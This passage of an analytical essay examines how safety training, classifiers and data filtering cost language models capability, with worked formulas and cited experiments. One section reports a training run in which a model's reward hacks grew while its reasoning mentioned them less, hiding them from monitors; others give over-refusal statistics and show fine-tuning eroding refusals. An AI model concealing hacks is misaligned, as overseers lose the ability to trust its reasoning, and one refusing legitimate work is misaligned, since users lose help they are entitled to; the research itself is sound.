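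The same experiments also test the effect of step size. As a baseline, the researchers merged the models from before and after safety training by averaging their parameters. An equal average halves the step, so a first-order effect should fall to 50% of its full size and a second-order effect to 25%.

They did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B after supervised training, after DPO, and after both in sequence. Six of the ten benchmarks moved in the same direction in all six full training runs. The table gives their average changes in percentage points.

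| Benchmark | Full step | Averaged model | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (resisting jailbreaks) | +40.0 | +20.0 | 50% |
| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | +38.0 | +20.7 | 55% |
| IFEval | −13.5 | −3.5 | 26% |
| MMLU | −1.8 | −0.5 | 27% |
| AdvGLUE (altered text) | −8.5 | −2.5 | 30% |
| SimpleQA | −1.9 | −0.9 | 48% |

Halving the step reduced the two safety gains by about half, as expected of first-order effects. It reduced three of the four capability losses by 70% or more, close to the 75% expected of a second-order effect. On these three tests, most of the loss therefore came from the size of the step, and a developer could have avoided it by taking half the step and keeping about half the safety gain.

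SimpleQA is the exception. Its loss looks first-order in this comparison, although removing the initial slope hardly helped. This is probably because full training left scores between 0.3% and 1.6%, too close to zero to fall much further, which can make a loss look proportional to the step when it isn't. Much of the drop may also come from a habit of refusing rather than from forgotten facts. When the researchers replaced the reference examples with school mathematics problems, the score still recovered to 3.4%, slightly above where it started.

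Individual runs varied a lot around these averages. On IFEval, 15% of the loss remained in one run and 37% in another, and in a third the averaged model scored slightly lower than the fully trained one. Even if 25% of the loss remains, that doesn't prove the model started at an optimum, since the random noise that Wolf and colleagues described for steering would produce the same result. Both starting models had also had some safety training, which makes the small first-order loss more surprising. If their developers had balanced safety against capability exactly, making the models safer should have caused a first-order loss of capability.

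*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of several ways to reduce the alignment tax, in which merging performed best. The survey defines the tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" require. "Inevitably" is too strong, given the LoRA runs that improved reasoning.

The experiments give little reason to expect a larger model to lose less simply because it is larger. Supervised safety training lowered IFEval scores by 5.4 points in a Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 points in one with 3 billion and 7.0 points in one with 7 billion. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 2022 finding that losses turned into gains at roughly 10 billion parameters, because all three models are smaller than that.

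### A cost that capability scores do not show

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The results concern reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers read a model's reasoning partly to catch this.

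Over the course of training, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. Someone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

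The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

A capability benchmark that checks only final answers would miss this loss, and scores on one that rewards successful hacks might even rise. The hilltop argument doesn't rule out the loss, because training had not maximized how openly the model described its hacks. A small intervention could therefore raise or lower that openness roughly in proportion to its size.

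## Does the argument cover filters on data, inputs and outputs?

The hilltop argument applies, with some changes, to filters on training data, but not to classifiers that block a model's inputs or outputs. A classifier doesn't change the model. It blocks whole answers, so the capability lost is proportional to the number of legitimate requests blocked. This number can still be small if the classifier scores harmful requests well above legitimate ones. Removing text from the training data shifts the optimum. If the removed share is small, average loss barely changes, but knowledge of the removed subject and related subjects falls roughly in proportion to that share.

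### What a blocked request costs

Suppose a model receives N requests, and a share h of them are harmful. A classifier scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer blocks every request that scores above a threshold. Let T be the share of harmful requests blocked and F the share of legitimate requests blocked, known as the false-positive rate. If a legitimate request is worth v on average, then

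cost = N(1 − h) · F · v

Each legitimate request that a filter blocks loses its full value, whether it is the first or the hundredth, so blocking half as many halves the total loss. A developer can reduce the loss per request by sending blocked requests to a weaker model. Then v is only the difference in value between the two models' answers.

As the developer lowers the threshold, T and F both rise from 0 to 1. The plot of T against F is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Its slope at any threshold is the frequency of that score among harmful requests divided by its frequency among legitimate ones. Random scores would produce a straight line with a slope of 1. A useful classifier's curve starts steep and then flattens, because the developer blocks obviously dangerous requests first and doubtful ones later.

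The slope at the origin, where the developer has blocked almost nothing, sets the price of the first few blocks:

legitimate requests blocked per harmful request blocked = (1 − h) / (h × slope)

If 1% of requests are harmful, a slope of 1 means blocking 99 legitimate requests for each harmful one, and a slope of 99 means blocking one legitimate request for each harmful one. For the loss to be second-order in the harm prevented, as it is near an optimum, the slope at the origin must be infinite, which means the highest scores must belong almost exclusively to harmful requests.

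In this example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Classifier A's false positives grow with the square of its true positives, while classifier B's grow linearly over this range.

| Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked by A | Legitimate requests blocked by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 20 | 8 | 40 |
| 40 | 32 | 80 |
| 80 | 128 | 160 |

Classifier B is about 50 times as likely to block a harmful request as a legitimate one, but legitimate requests are 99 times as common, so it blocks about two of them for every harmful one. Raising its threshold doesn't improve that ratio. With classifier A, a developer who accepts half the safety gain, blocking 40 harmful requests instead of 80, blocks only a quarter as many legitimate requests. This tradeoff has the same shape as the hilltop curve, but it arises because classifier A ranks requests well, and it would look the same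 if the underlying model were badly trained.

Each additional harmful request blocked also requires blocking more legitimate ones, just as each additional gain in safety reduced capability by more in the earlier formula. At 80 harmful requests, classifier A has blocked an average of 1.6 legitimate requests for each harmful one, but blocking the next harmful request would block about 3.2 more legitimate ones. If a legitimate request is worth $1 and a harmful one does $2 of damage, the developer should set A to block 50 harmful requests, and gains nothing from B at any threshold. If a harmful request could contribute to a catastrophe, a developer would reasonably block far more legitimate requests than this.

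### When legitimate requests look dangerous

False-positive rates depend heavily on what a user asks about. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic that screens requests and answers against written rules about forbidden content. The system refused little ordinary traffic, but it wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 1.50% of those in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A working chemist could therefore have about a quarter of their chemistry requests blocked, while the average user would rarely be refused. The blocked requests may also be more valuable than average, since they include expert work.

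Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. This suggests that the mistakes come partly from classifiers interpreting chemistry poorly, which developers can fix. But a larger classifier needs more computing power for every request it checks, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce that amount.

Over-refusal, where a model refuses legitimate requests, can also occur without a separate classifier. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences they were supposed to screen for hazards.

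| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Benign sequences refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 11.5 |

Each row gives one point on a ROC curve, and the ratio is the average slope between the origin and that point. If these rates held for the 10,000 requests in the example, Opus 4.8 would refuse 76 harmful requests and about 650 legitimate ones, while Sonnet 5 would refuse 83 and about 3,700. The uncertainty ranges for toxin sequences overlap, so Sonnet 5's extra refusals may have prevented no additional harm. Because the task was screening, even refusing to examine a toxin left useful work undone.

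Content moderation presents a similar difficulty because a moderator has to read offensive material to judge it. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for this work, left some models out of its main analysis because they refused so often. GPT-oss 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, failed to respond to more than 90% of the items. Most refusals from the GPT-oss models were empty responses, so faults other than excessive caution may explain some of them.

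### One model with and without its safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has certain safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer the requests they flag. The two versions have identical parameters, so differences between their scores directly measure how much the classifiers lower performance. The table gives both versions' scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

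| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 95.5% | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software engineering) | 80.3% | 80% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% |

On Terminal-Bench, the classifiers diverted 20.9% of attempts to Opus 4.8, which finished them. Opus 4.8 scores 82.7% on the whole test, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the diverted attempts had been typical, the score would have fallen by about 20.9% of 5.3 points, or 1.1 points. It actually fell by 3.7 points, which works out to about 18 points on the diverted attempts. The classifiers may have tended to divert tasks on which the stronger model has an unusually large lead, or changing models partway through may itself hurt performance. Some of the gap could also be noise, since the test has only 89 tasks.

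Ordinary use triggers the safeguards less often. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. It also says that Anthropic tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they divert most requests about biology and chemistry. The intervention is therefore large for a biologist, even though it is small on average.

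The news article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside evaluators found the same concentration. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate science test, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Anthropic reports 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions, so sending the refused questions to a good second model lowered the score by about one point, while refusing them outright lowered it by about 38. On that test, the handling of flagged requests affected the score much more than the number of requests the classifiers flagged.

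Anthropic published another pair of scores in September, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports 55.8% with safeguards and 60.9% without on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-processor performance. None concerns cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. paddo calls the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. That is too confident, because the difference between two independent scores would then have a standard error of nearly three points. Anthropic also states in a footnote that the scores reflect "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so users may lose less than five points.

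Better ranking has since reduced false positives. According to Anthropic's figures, as reported by paddo, the newer cyber classifiers mistakenly block 60% fewer legitimate requests, and the biology classifiers flag 85% fewer benign questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 says that the company kept a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyber tasks, and that the classifiers will still block some benign uses. A developer can therefore use an improvement in the ROC curve either to reduce false positives or to increase protection.

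Sending requests to a weaker model can also reduce the safety gain. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallback measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic has still kept the arrangement, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards.

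### Retraining without part of the data

Filtering the training data is closer to the original argument, because the developer trains a new model to a new optimum. Let s be the share of text removed, A the average loss on the text that remains and B the average loss on the removed text. The original model minimizes (1 − s)A + sB, and the new one minimizes A alone. Let b be the gradient of B at the original optimum and H the curvature matrix of A. For small s, the parameters move by about sH⁻¹b, a distance proportional to the share removed. With K = b'H⁻¹b, it follows that

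rise in loss on the removed text: sK

rise in average loss on all the original text: ½s²K

fall in loss on the remaining text: ½s²K

The rise in average loss is second-order because the original model was at the minimum of that average. The loss on the remaining text falls slightly because the new model no longer has to fit the removed subject. The loss on a neighbouring subject with gradient n changes by s(n'H⁻¹b), which is first-order. It rises if learning the removed text had helped with that subject.

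A model with one parameter, x, illustrates how much removing a subject from the training data can change the losses. Suppose the loss is x² on general text, (x − 1)² on the removed subject, and (x − 0.5)² on a neighbouring subject too rare to affect training. Training on everything sets x to s, the removed subject's share of the data, and training without that subject sets x to 0.

| Share removed | Change in loss on general text | On the neighbouring subject | On the removed subject |
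|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0001 | +0.0099 | +0.0199 |
| 2% | −0.0004 | +0.0196 | +0.0396 |

The formula fails when the remaining text contains nothing about the removed subject. If a filter removes every document that contains a fact, the loss on the remaining text has no curvature in the parameters that would have stored it. K is then infinite, and the model never learns the fact, however small a share of the data those documents were. The developer wants this for a dangerous fact, but the model also fails to learn any harmless fact that appeared only in those documents.

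The calculation also assumes that training reaches an optimum and that the amount of text doesn't matter. But more text lowers the final loss, so if a developer doesn't replace the removed text, the loss on every subject rises slightly, roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, removing 8.4% of 550 billion training tokens would raise the loss by about 0.003.

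### What the data-filtering experiments found

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of all documents in that stage. They made up for the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Running the blocklist and classifier together used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

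The filtered models scored about as low as guessing would on one test of biothreat-related knowledge, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material. This matches the theory's prediction for distant subjects, but the finding doesn't cover harmless biology, where the theory predicts a first-order loss.

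Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked more closely at the neighbouring subjects in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They scored every document with a classifier for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then removed documents above various thresholds and trained a new model each time. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant drop on general knowledge, code or prose. When they filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology.

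These findings fit the theory but don't test it strictly. The total safety gain was 2.9 percentage points and each score was uncertain by 0.4 points, so a small first-order loss on a harmless subject could easily have gone unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good score on test documents doesn't guarantee a good filter. A ROC curve describes a classifier's performance only on the kind of text used to measure it. Their most accurate classifier on documents written by a language model was a large model prompted with a set of rules, but adding it as a second check on real training text produced a filter that slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge.

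Filtering smaller pieces of text does less harm to related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. They compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, training models with 521 million parameters after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens preserved more knowledge of biology because it produces fewer false positives than a document filter, which also discards the harmless sentences around a medical one.

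With token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology, other sciences or the humanities. Both methods were more effective on larger models. The loss on medicine is far too large for a first-order approximation to apply, and it resembles the case in which a model can no longer learn the subject from the remaining text.

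Legitimate users can recover some of the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They suggest that a company could therefore give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

How much capability filtering removes is harder to determine for leading commercial models. According to OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company filtered harmful content from pre-training, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that AI companies reveal very little about this work. Anthropic has also warned that some dangerous capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. A more accurate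 filter would not help with those, because the model would learn both the harmful skill and the useful one from the same text.

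## How large can an intervention be before the cost stops being small?

How large an intervention can safely be depends on its direction, because the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. In one study, rounding most of the weights in a 32-billion-parameter model to 4 bits lowered benchmark accuracy by less than half a point. In another, setting a few weights to zero in a smaller model destroyed its ability to predict text. The safe range can also shrink as a model improves, because the last stage of training brings the model closest to an optimum and tends to sharpen the curvature around it.

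### Steep and flat directions

Near an optimum, a step of length L reduces capability by about ½κL², where κ is the curvature of capability in the step's direction. A developer who will accept a loss of b can therefore take a step of length √(2b/κ). If one direction has a million times the curvature of another, a step along it has to be a thousand times shorter for the same loss.

Most directions in a large model are probably nearly flat. Suppose a model has a billion parameters, with a curvature of 100 in ten directions and none in the rest. The average curvature is one millionth, so a step in a typical random direction can be 10,000 times as long as a step in one of the steep directions and raise the loss by the same amount. We therefore can't use experiments with random noise to predict how much a deliberately chosen safety intervention will raise the loss.

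*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compares equal-length changes in random directions and in the worst direction. Changes in most directions preserve capabilities, but in the worst direction every capability drops sharply after a short distance.

Super weights, single parameters whose removal can wreck a model, are an extreme case. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the known super weights to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B, an open model with 1.28 billion parameters, and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. The damage looked much smaller on a multiple-choice science test, where OLMo-7B's score fell from 73.3% to 60.5%.

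Super weights are unusually large, so setting one to zero moves the parameters farther than deleting an ordinary weight does. But size can't be the whole explanation, because in five other models Subramanian and colleagues deleted weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights that a search by size doesn't find.

### Where the square stops holding

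The formula ½κL² treats curvature as constant along the step. If curvature changes with distance at rate c, the next term in the Taylor series is cL³/6. This term is cL/(3κ) times the quadratic one, so the formula is accurate to about 10% for steps shorter than 0.3κ/c.

If the capability loss is 50x² + 50x³, then κ is 100 and c is 300. At x = 0.1 the loss is 0.55, close to the quadratic prediction of 0.5. At x = 0.5 the loss is 18.75 and at x = −0.5 it is 6.25, while the quadratic predicts 12.5 for both. The loss can therefore be larger or smaller than predicted when x is outside the range where the quadratic is accurate.

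Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the quadratic directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. They then compared the actual rise in loss on the pre-training text with ½κL², using the curvature at the start of fine-tuning and the change fine-tuning made. The two agreed closely at low fine-tuning learning rates. At higher rates the formula usually overestimated the rise, and its error grew with the length of pre-training.

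In these runs, the quadratic was a rough upper limit on the damage. This is reassuring, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it, and the models were tiny.

### Rounding the weights

Much of the evidence on small changes comes from quantization, because it changes almost every weight slightly and developers do it routinely. Each bit removed roughly doubles the gaps between the values a weight can take. This quadruples the squared rounding error, so a second-order loss should also quadruple.

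*Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) derives this relationship for language models. Its theorem gives the rise in perplexity as a sum over layers, where each layer adds its squared relative error times a constant. The proof assumes that perplexity is smooth and that the trained weights are at a local minimum of it. The predictions matched measurements well from 8 bits down to 3, a range over which the squared error grows about a thousandfold, but the theorem stops applying below 3 bits.

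This is good evidence that the cost grows with the square of the change's size, but weak evidence that it does so because the model is at an optimum. Malinovskii and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't require the model to be at a local minimum if the rounding errors average to zero. The first-order effects then cancel, as they do in the noise explanation of steering.

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights in the main layers of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits, with no adjustment to compensate. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 points, mostly because the score on one test of common-sense reasoning fell by 2.4 points. The text predictions changed more than the benchmark scores would lead one to expect, with a different most likely next token at 8% to 13% of positions.

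Their figures also show whether the model started at an optimum. If a model's probabilities match a body of text exactly, any change raises the next-word loss by the KL divergence from the original model. On web text the divergence was 0.045, but the loss rose by only 0.019. The rise was also about half the divergence or less on encyclopedia text and mathematics problems. The model's probabilities therefore didn't match these texts exactly, and part of the rounding error improved them.

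Training seems to make a network more tolerant of rounding. When Chen, Beyer and colleagues rounded a version of the model with random, untrained weights, the weights changed by almost the same proportion as in the trained model, but the error in the final activations was 5.5 times as large. In the trained model, the new error from each layer tends to point against the error carried over from earlier layers, so the two partly cancel. When the researchers removed this cancellation from the middle layers, the final error relative to the activations nearly tripled.

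A developer can also shorten the step without changing the model. Jokar (2026) explains in *Transforms for LLM Quantization* that 4-bit rounding is hard mainly because of a few extreme values. Weights or activations in a group share one scale, set by the largest value, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for the rest. Many methods therefore rotate the numbers before rounding to spread the outlier across the group, and build the reverse rotation into the neighbouring calculation. Without rounding, the rotated model would produce the same outputs as the original.

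### More pre-training, more damage

A trained network tolerates rounding better than an untrained one, but further training can reduce that tolerance. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

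At first, the models improved faster than their sensitivity to noise grew, so longer training still produced a better model after noise was added. Eventually the damage from noise grew faster than the improvement, and further training made the noisy model worse. This happened earlier in training when there was more noise.

Fine-tuning the 30-million-parameter models at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Tuning the learning rate for each model, as developers normally do, helped in some cases. But in four of six tasks, longer pre-training eventually worsened perplexity on web text, even at the learning rate that was best for the new task.

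Springer, Goyal and colleagues explain the effect with a simple linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, starting with the largest. Learning a pattern of size σ removes σ² from the error. But noise can then disrupt that pattern, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 1, learning a pattern of size 3 reduces the noisy network's error by up to 6, while learning one of size 0.5 raises it by at least 0.25. Late in training only small patterns remain, so learning each one adds more error under noise than it removes.

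OLMo-1B showed a similar decline across saved versions from its public training run. Before instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It then performed about as well as the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

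The researchers did not see this decline in tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less vulnerable, or these may not have trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to decline beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per parameter, while the larger models had trained on only about 430 per parameter at 3 trillion tokens.

### Why late training sharpens the curvature

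The damage from quantization may depend less on the number of training tokens than on the learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured this damage throughout the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early, stayed nearly constant for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then rose sharply once the learning rate began to fall.

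They also trained their own 160-million-parameter models for different lengths of time, up to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate fell, quantization damaged all of them to a similar degree, and their measured curvature rose at the same stage.

The usual explanation starts with Cohen and colleagues' finding that, in noise-free training, curvature rises until the training steps begin to overshoot. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, this happens at a curvature of 2/η, so halving the learning rate doubles the highest curvature at which training remains stable. Language model training uses more complicated optimizers, so this exact limit may not apply, but *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports rising curvature during training in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

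In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) connected this rise to the loss of general skills during fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned successive versions of SmolLM3, that loss jumped at the stage where the learning rate had started to fall. They acknowledge that this timing doesn't prove causation.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain all of the damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, so a different final rate can't account for those results. But they lowered it gradually over the whole run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues instead kept the rate constant until a short decline at the end, and found that the damage grew slowly with more tokens in a 70-million-parameter model and didn't grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

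In either case, the final fall in the learning rate brings the model closer to the minimum of its loss, which makes the first premise of the hilltop argument more accurate, but it can also increase the second-order drop in capability from an intervention. Suppose model A has a capability of 80 − 50x² and stopped training at x = 0.02, while model B has a capability of 80 − 200x² and reached its exact peak at x = 0.

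| Step in x | Capability lost by A | Capability lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 8.0 |

Model B loses less capability than the less thoroughly optimized model for steps shorter than about 0.013, and more for longer steps. A developer planning a large safety intervention might therefore prefer to start from the less optimized model.

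Developers can also train for flatness. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training away from sharp minima. Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B with SAM for a final 50 billion tokens. The model scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 after ordinary training, but it lost 40% less performance under 4-bit quantization and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. SAM helped on three of the four fine-tuning datasets they tried. None of the four was a safety dataset, although the same reasoning should apply to one.

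### When ordinary fine-tuning erodes safety

Ordinary fine-tuning can damage safety, much as safety fine-tuning can damage capability. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that the model starts at an optimum for safety and that a developer then trains it on something unrelated, such as mathematics, so the loss of safety is second-order. If only a few directions have high curvature for safety, an unrelated update should mostly miss them, like the random step in the billion-parameter example.

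Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues propose that this happens because the path of training bends. The first updates may follow a direction in which safety barely changes, but the fine-tuning loss is curved, so its gradient turns as the parameters change. Later updates can then point partly in a direction in which safety changes sharply.

Let a be the acceleration of the parameters into that direction and λ the curvature of safety along it. After training for a time t, the model has moved about ½at² in the steep direction, so

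loss of safety ≈ ½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. The table uses λ = 100 and a = 0.2, and compares this path with one that moves in the steep direction at a constant speed of 0.1 from the start.

| Training time | Safety lost on the straight path | Safety lost on the bending path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 40.5 |

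A developer who checked safety only at time 0.5 would think the bending path was safer. The loss still grows with the square of the distance moved in the steep direction, but that distance grows with the square of the training time, so the loss grows with the fourth power of the training time.

The theorem covers only early training, and only models in which the path bends this way. The main experiments tested other parts of the theory and confirmed that the curvature of safety is concentrated in a few directions. In fully fine-tuned models, updates that overlapped more with those directions generally harmed safety more, although one dataset was an exception. Under LoRA, the overlap did not predict harm. The assumption that the model starts at a safety optimum is also doubtful when developers balanced safety against capability, because safety would then have a slope at the start.

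The same bending could make safety fine-tuning harm capability more than its first updates suggest. This would fit the earlier results on instruction following, where most of the loss arose during training.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little ordinary training it takes to weaken refusals. They gave two models extra safety training until neither complied with any request in a test of harmful prompts, then fine-tuned each on 100 ordinary instruction examples.

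| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 11.0% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 2.5% | 73.7% | 73.8% |

Full fine-tuning lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so it was a large step for capability as well as safety. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild compared with the loss of safety, which is fair for Qwen but less so for Llama. LoRA did much less damage to both safety and capability, although it protected the model less as the amount of training data grew. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model trained with LoRA answered 31% of the harmful requests.

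Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to curvature in the last layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 examples, their measure of curvature in the final layer rose 11.2-fold for safety and 1.2-fold for a science question task. If they are right, the curvature measured before fine-tuning would have greatly understated the danger. The third-order term is meant to correct this error.

But the rise may partly be an effect of refusals becoming less likely, rather than a cause. The measure uses the squared gradient of the probability that the model gives to a refusal, and that gradient tends to grow as the probability falls, whatever the reason.

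A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that the last layers are responsible. The researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations at the start of its answer with those of the model before fine-tuning, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept its ability to recognize harmful requests but lost the connection between recognizing them and refusing. After training on just ten safety examples, it again answered none of the harmful requests.

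## What happens when behaviour changes in jumps?

A tiny change to a language model can flip an individual answer from right to wrong, but few answers are close enough to flipping for this to show in an average score. Jumps alone therefore do limited damage to the argument that small interventions reduce capability only slightly. Long tasks are a bigger problem because, when one mistake ruins a task, the largest intervention a developer can make without losing too much capability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps. It shrinks less if the model can correct its mistakes.

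### Kinks, plateaus and jumps

A small step from the level top of a smooth hill loses almost no height, but a score can also peak at a kink, like the ridge of a roof, where even a small step loses height in proportion to its length. In the earlier example with two tasks, the losses were (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², and their average was flat at its lowest point, x = 0. Suppose the developer judges the model by its worse task instead. The larger of the two losses is also lowest at x = 0, where it equals 1, but it rises to about 1.10 at x = 0.05 and 1.21 at x = 0.1. This increase is first-order even though x = 0 is the exact optimum of the developer's score.

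A score can also stay constant over a range of steps (a plateau) and then change all at once (a jump). Plateaus and jumps are common in tests of language models because testers often have the model output its most likely token each time and then mark the answer right or wrong. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 40%, and each unit of steering lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by one.

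| Steering strength | Probability of "Paris" | Output | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | Paris | 1 |
| 0.2 | 55.1% | Paris | 1 |
| 0.4 | 50.1% | Paris | 1 |
| 0.41 | 49.9% | Lyon | 0 |

Steering at 0.4 doesn't affect the mark on this question, but steering at 0.41 loses the whole mark. If the two cities had started with almost equal probabilities, an arbitrarily small amount of steering could have lost the same mark. The probability of "Paris" falls smoothly as steering increases. If the model samples each token according to its probability instead of always picking the most likely one, the expected mark also changes smoothly.

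The choice between complying and refusing can jump in the same way. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so a small shift in the probabilities of its first words can turn a full answer into a refusal. If the request was legitimate, the response loses all its value. On a plateau, a safety intervention may also show no benefit. When a model is far from refusing a harmful request, a small push towards refusal doesn't change its answer.

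### Many small jumps in one average

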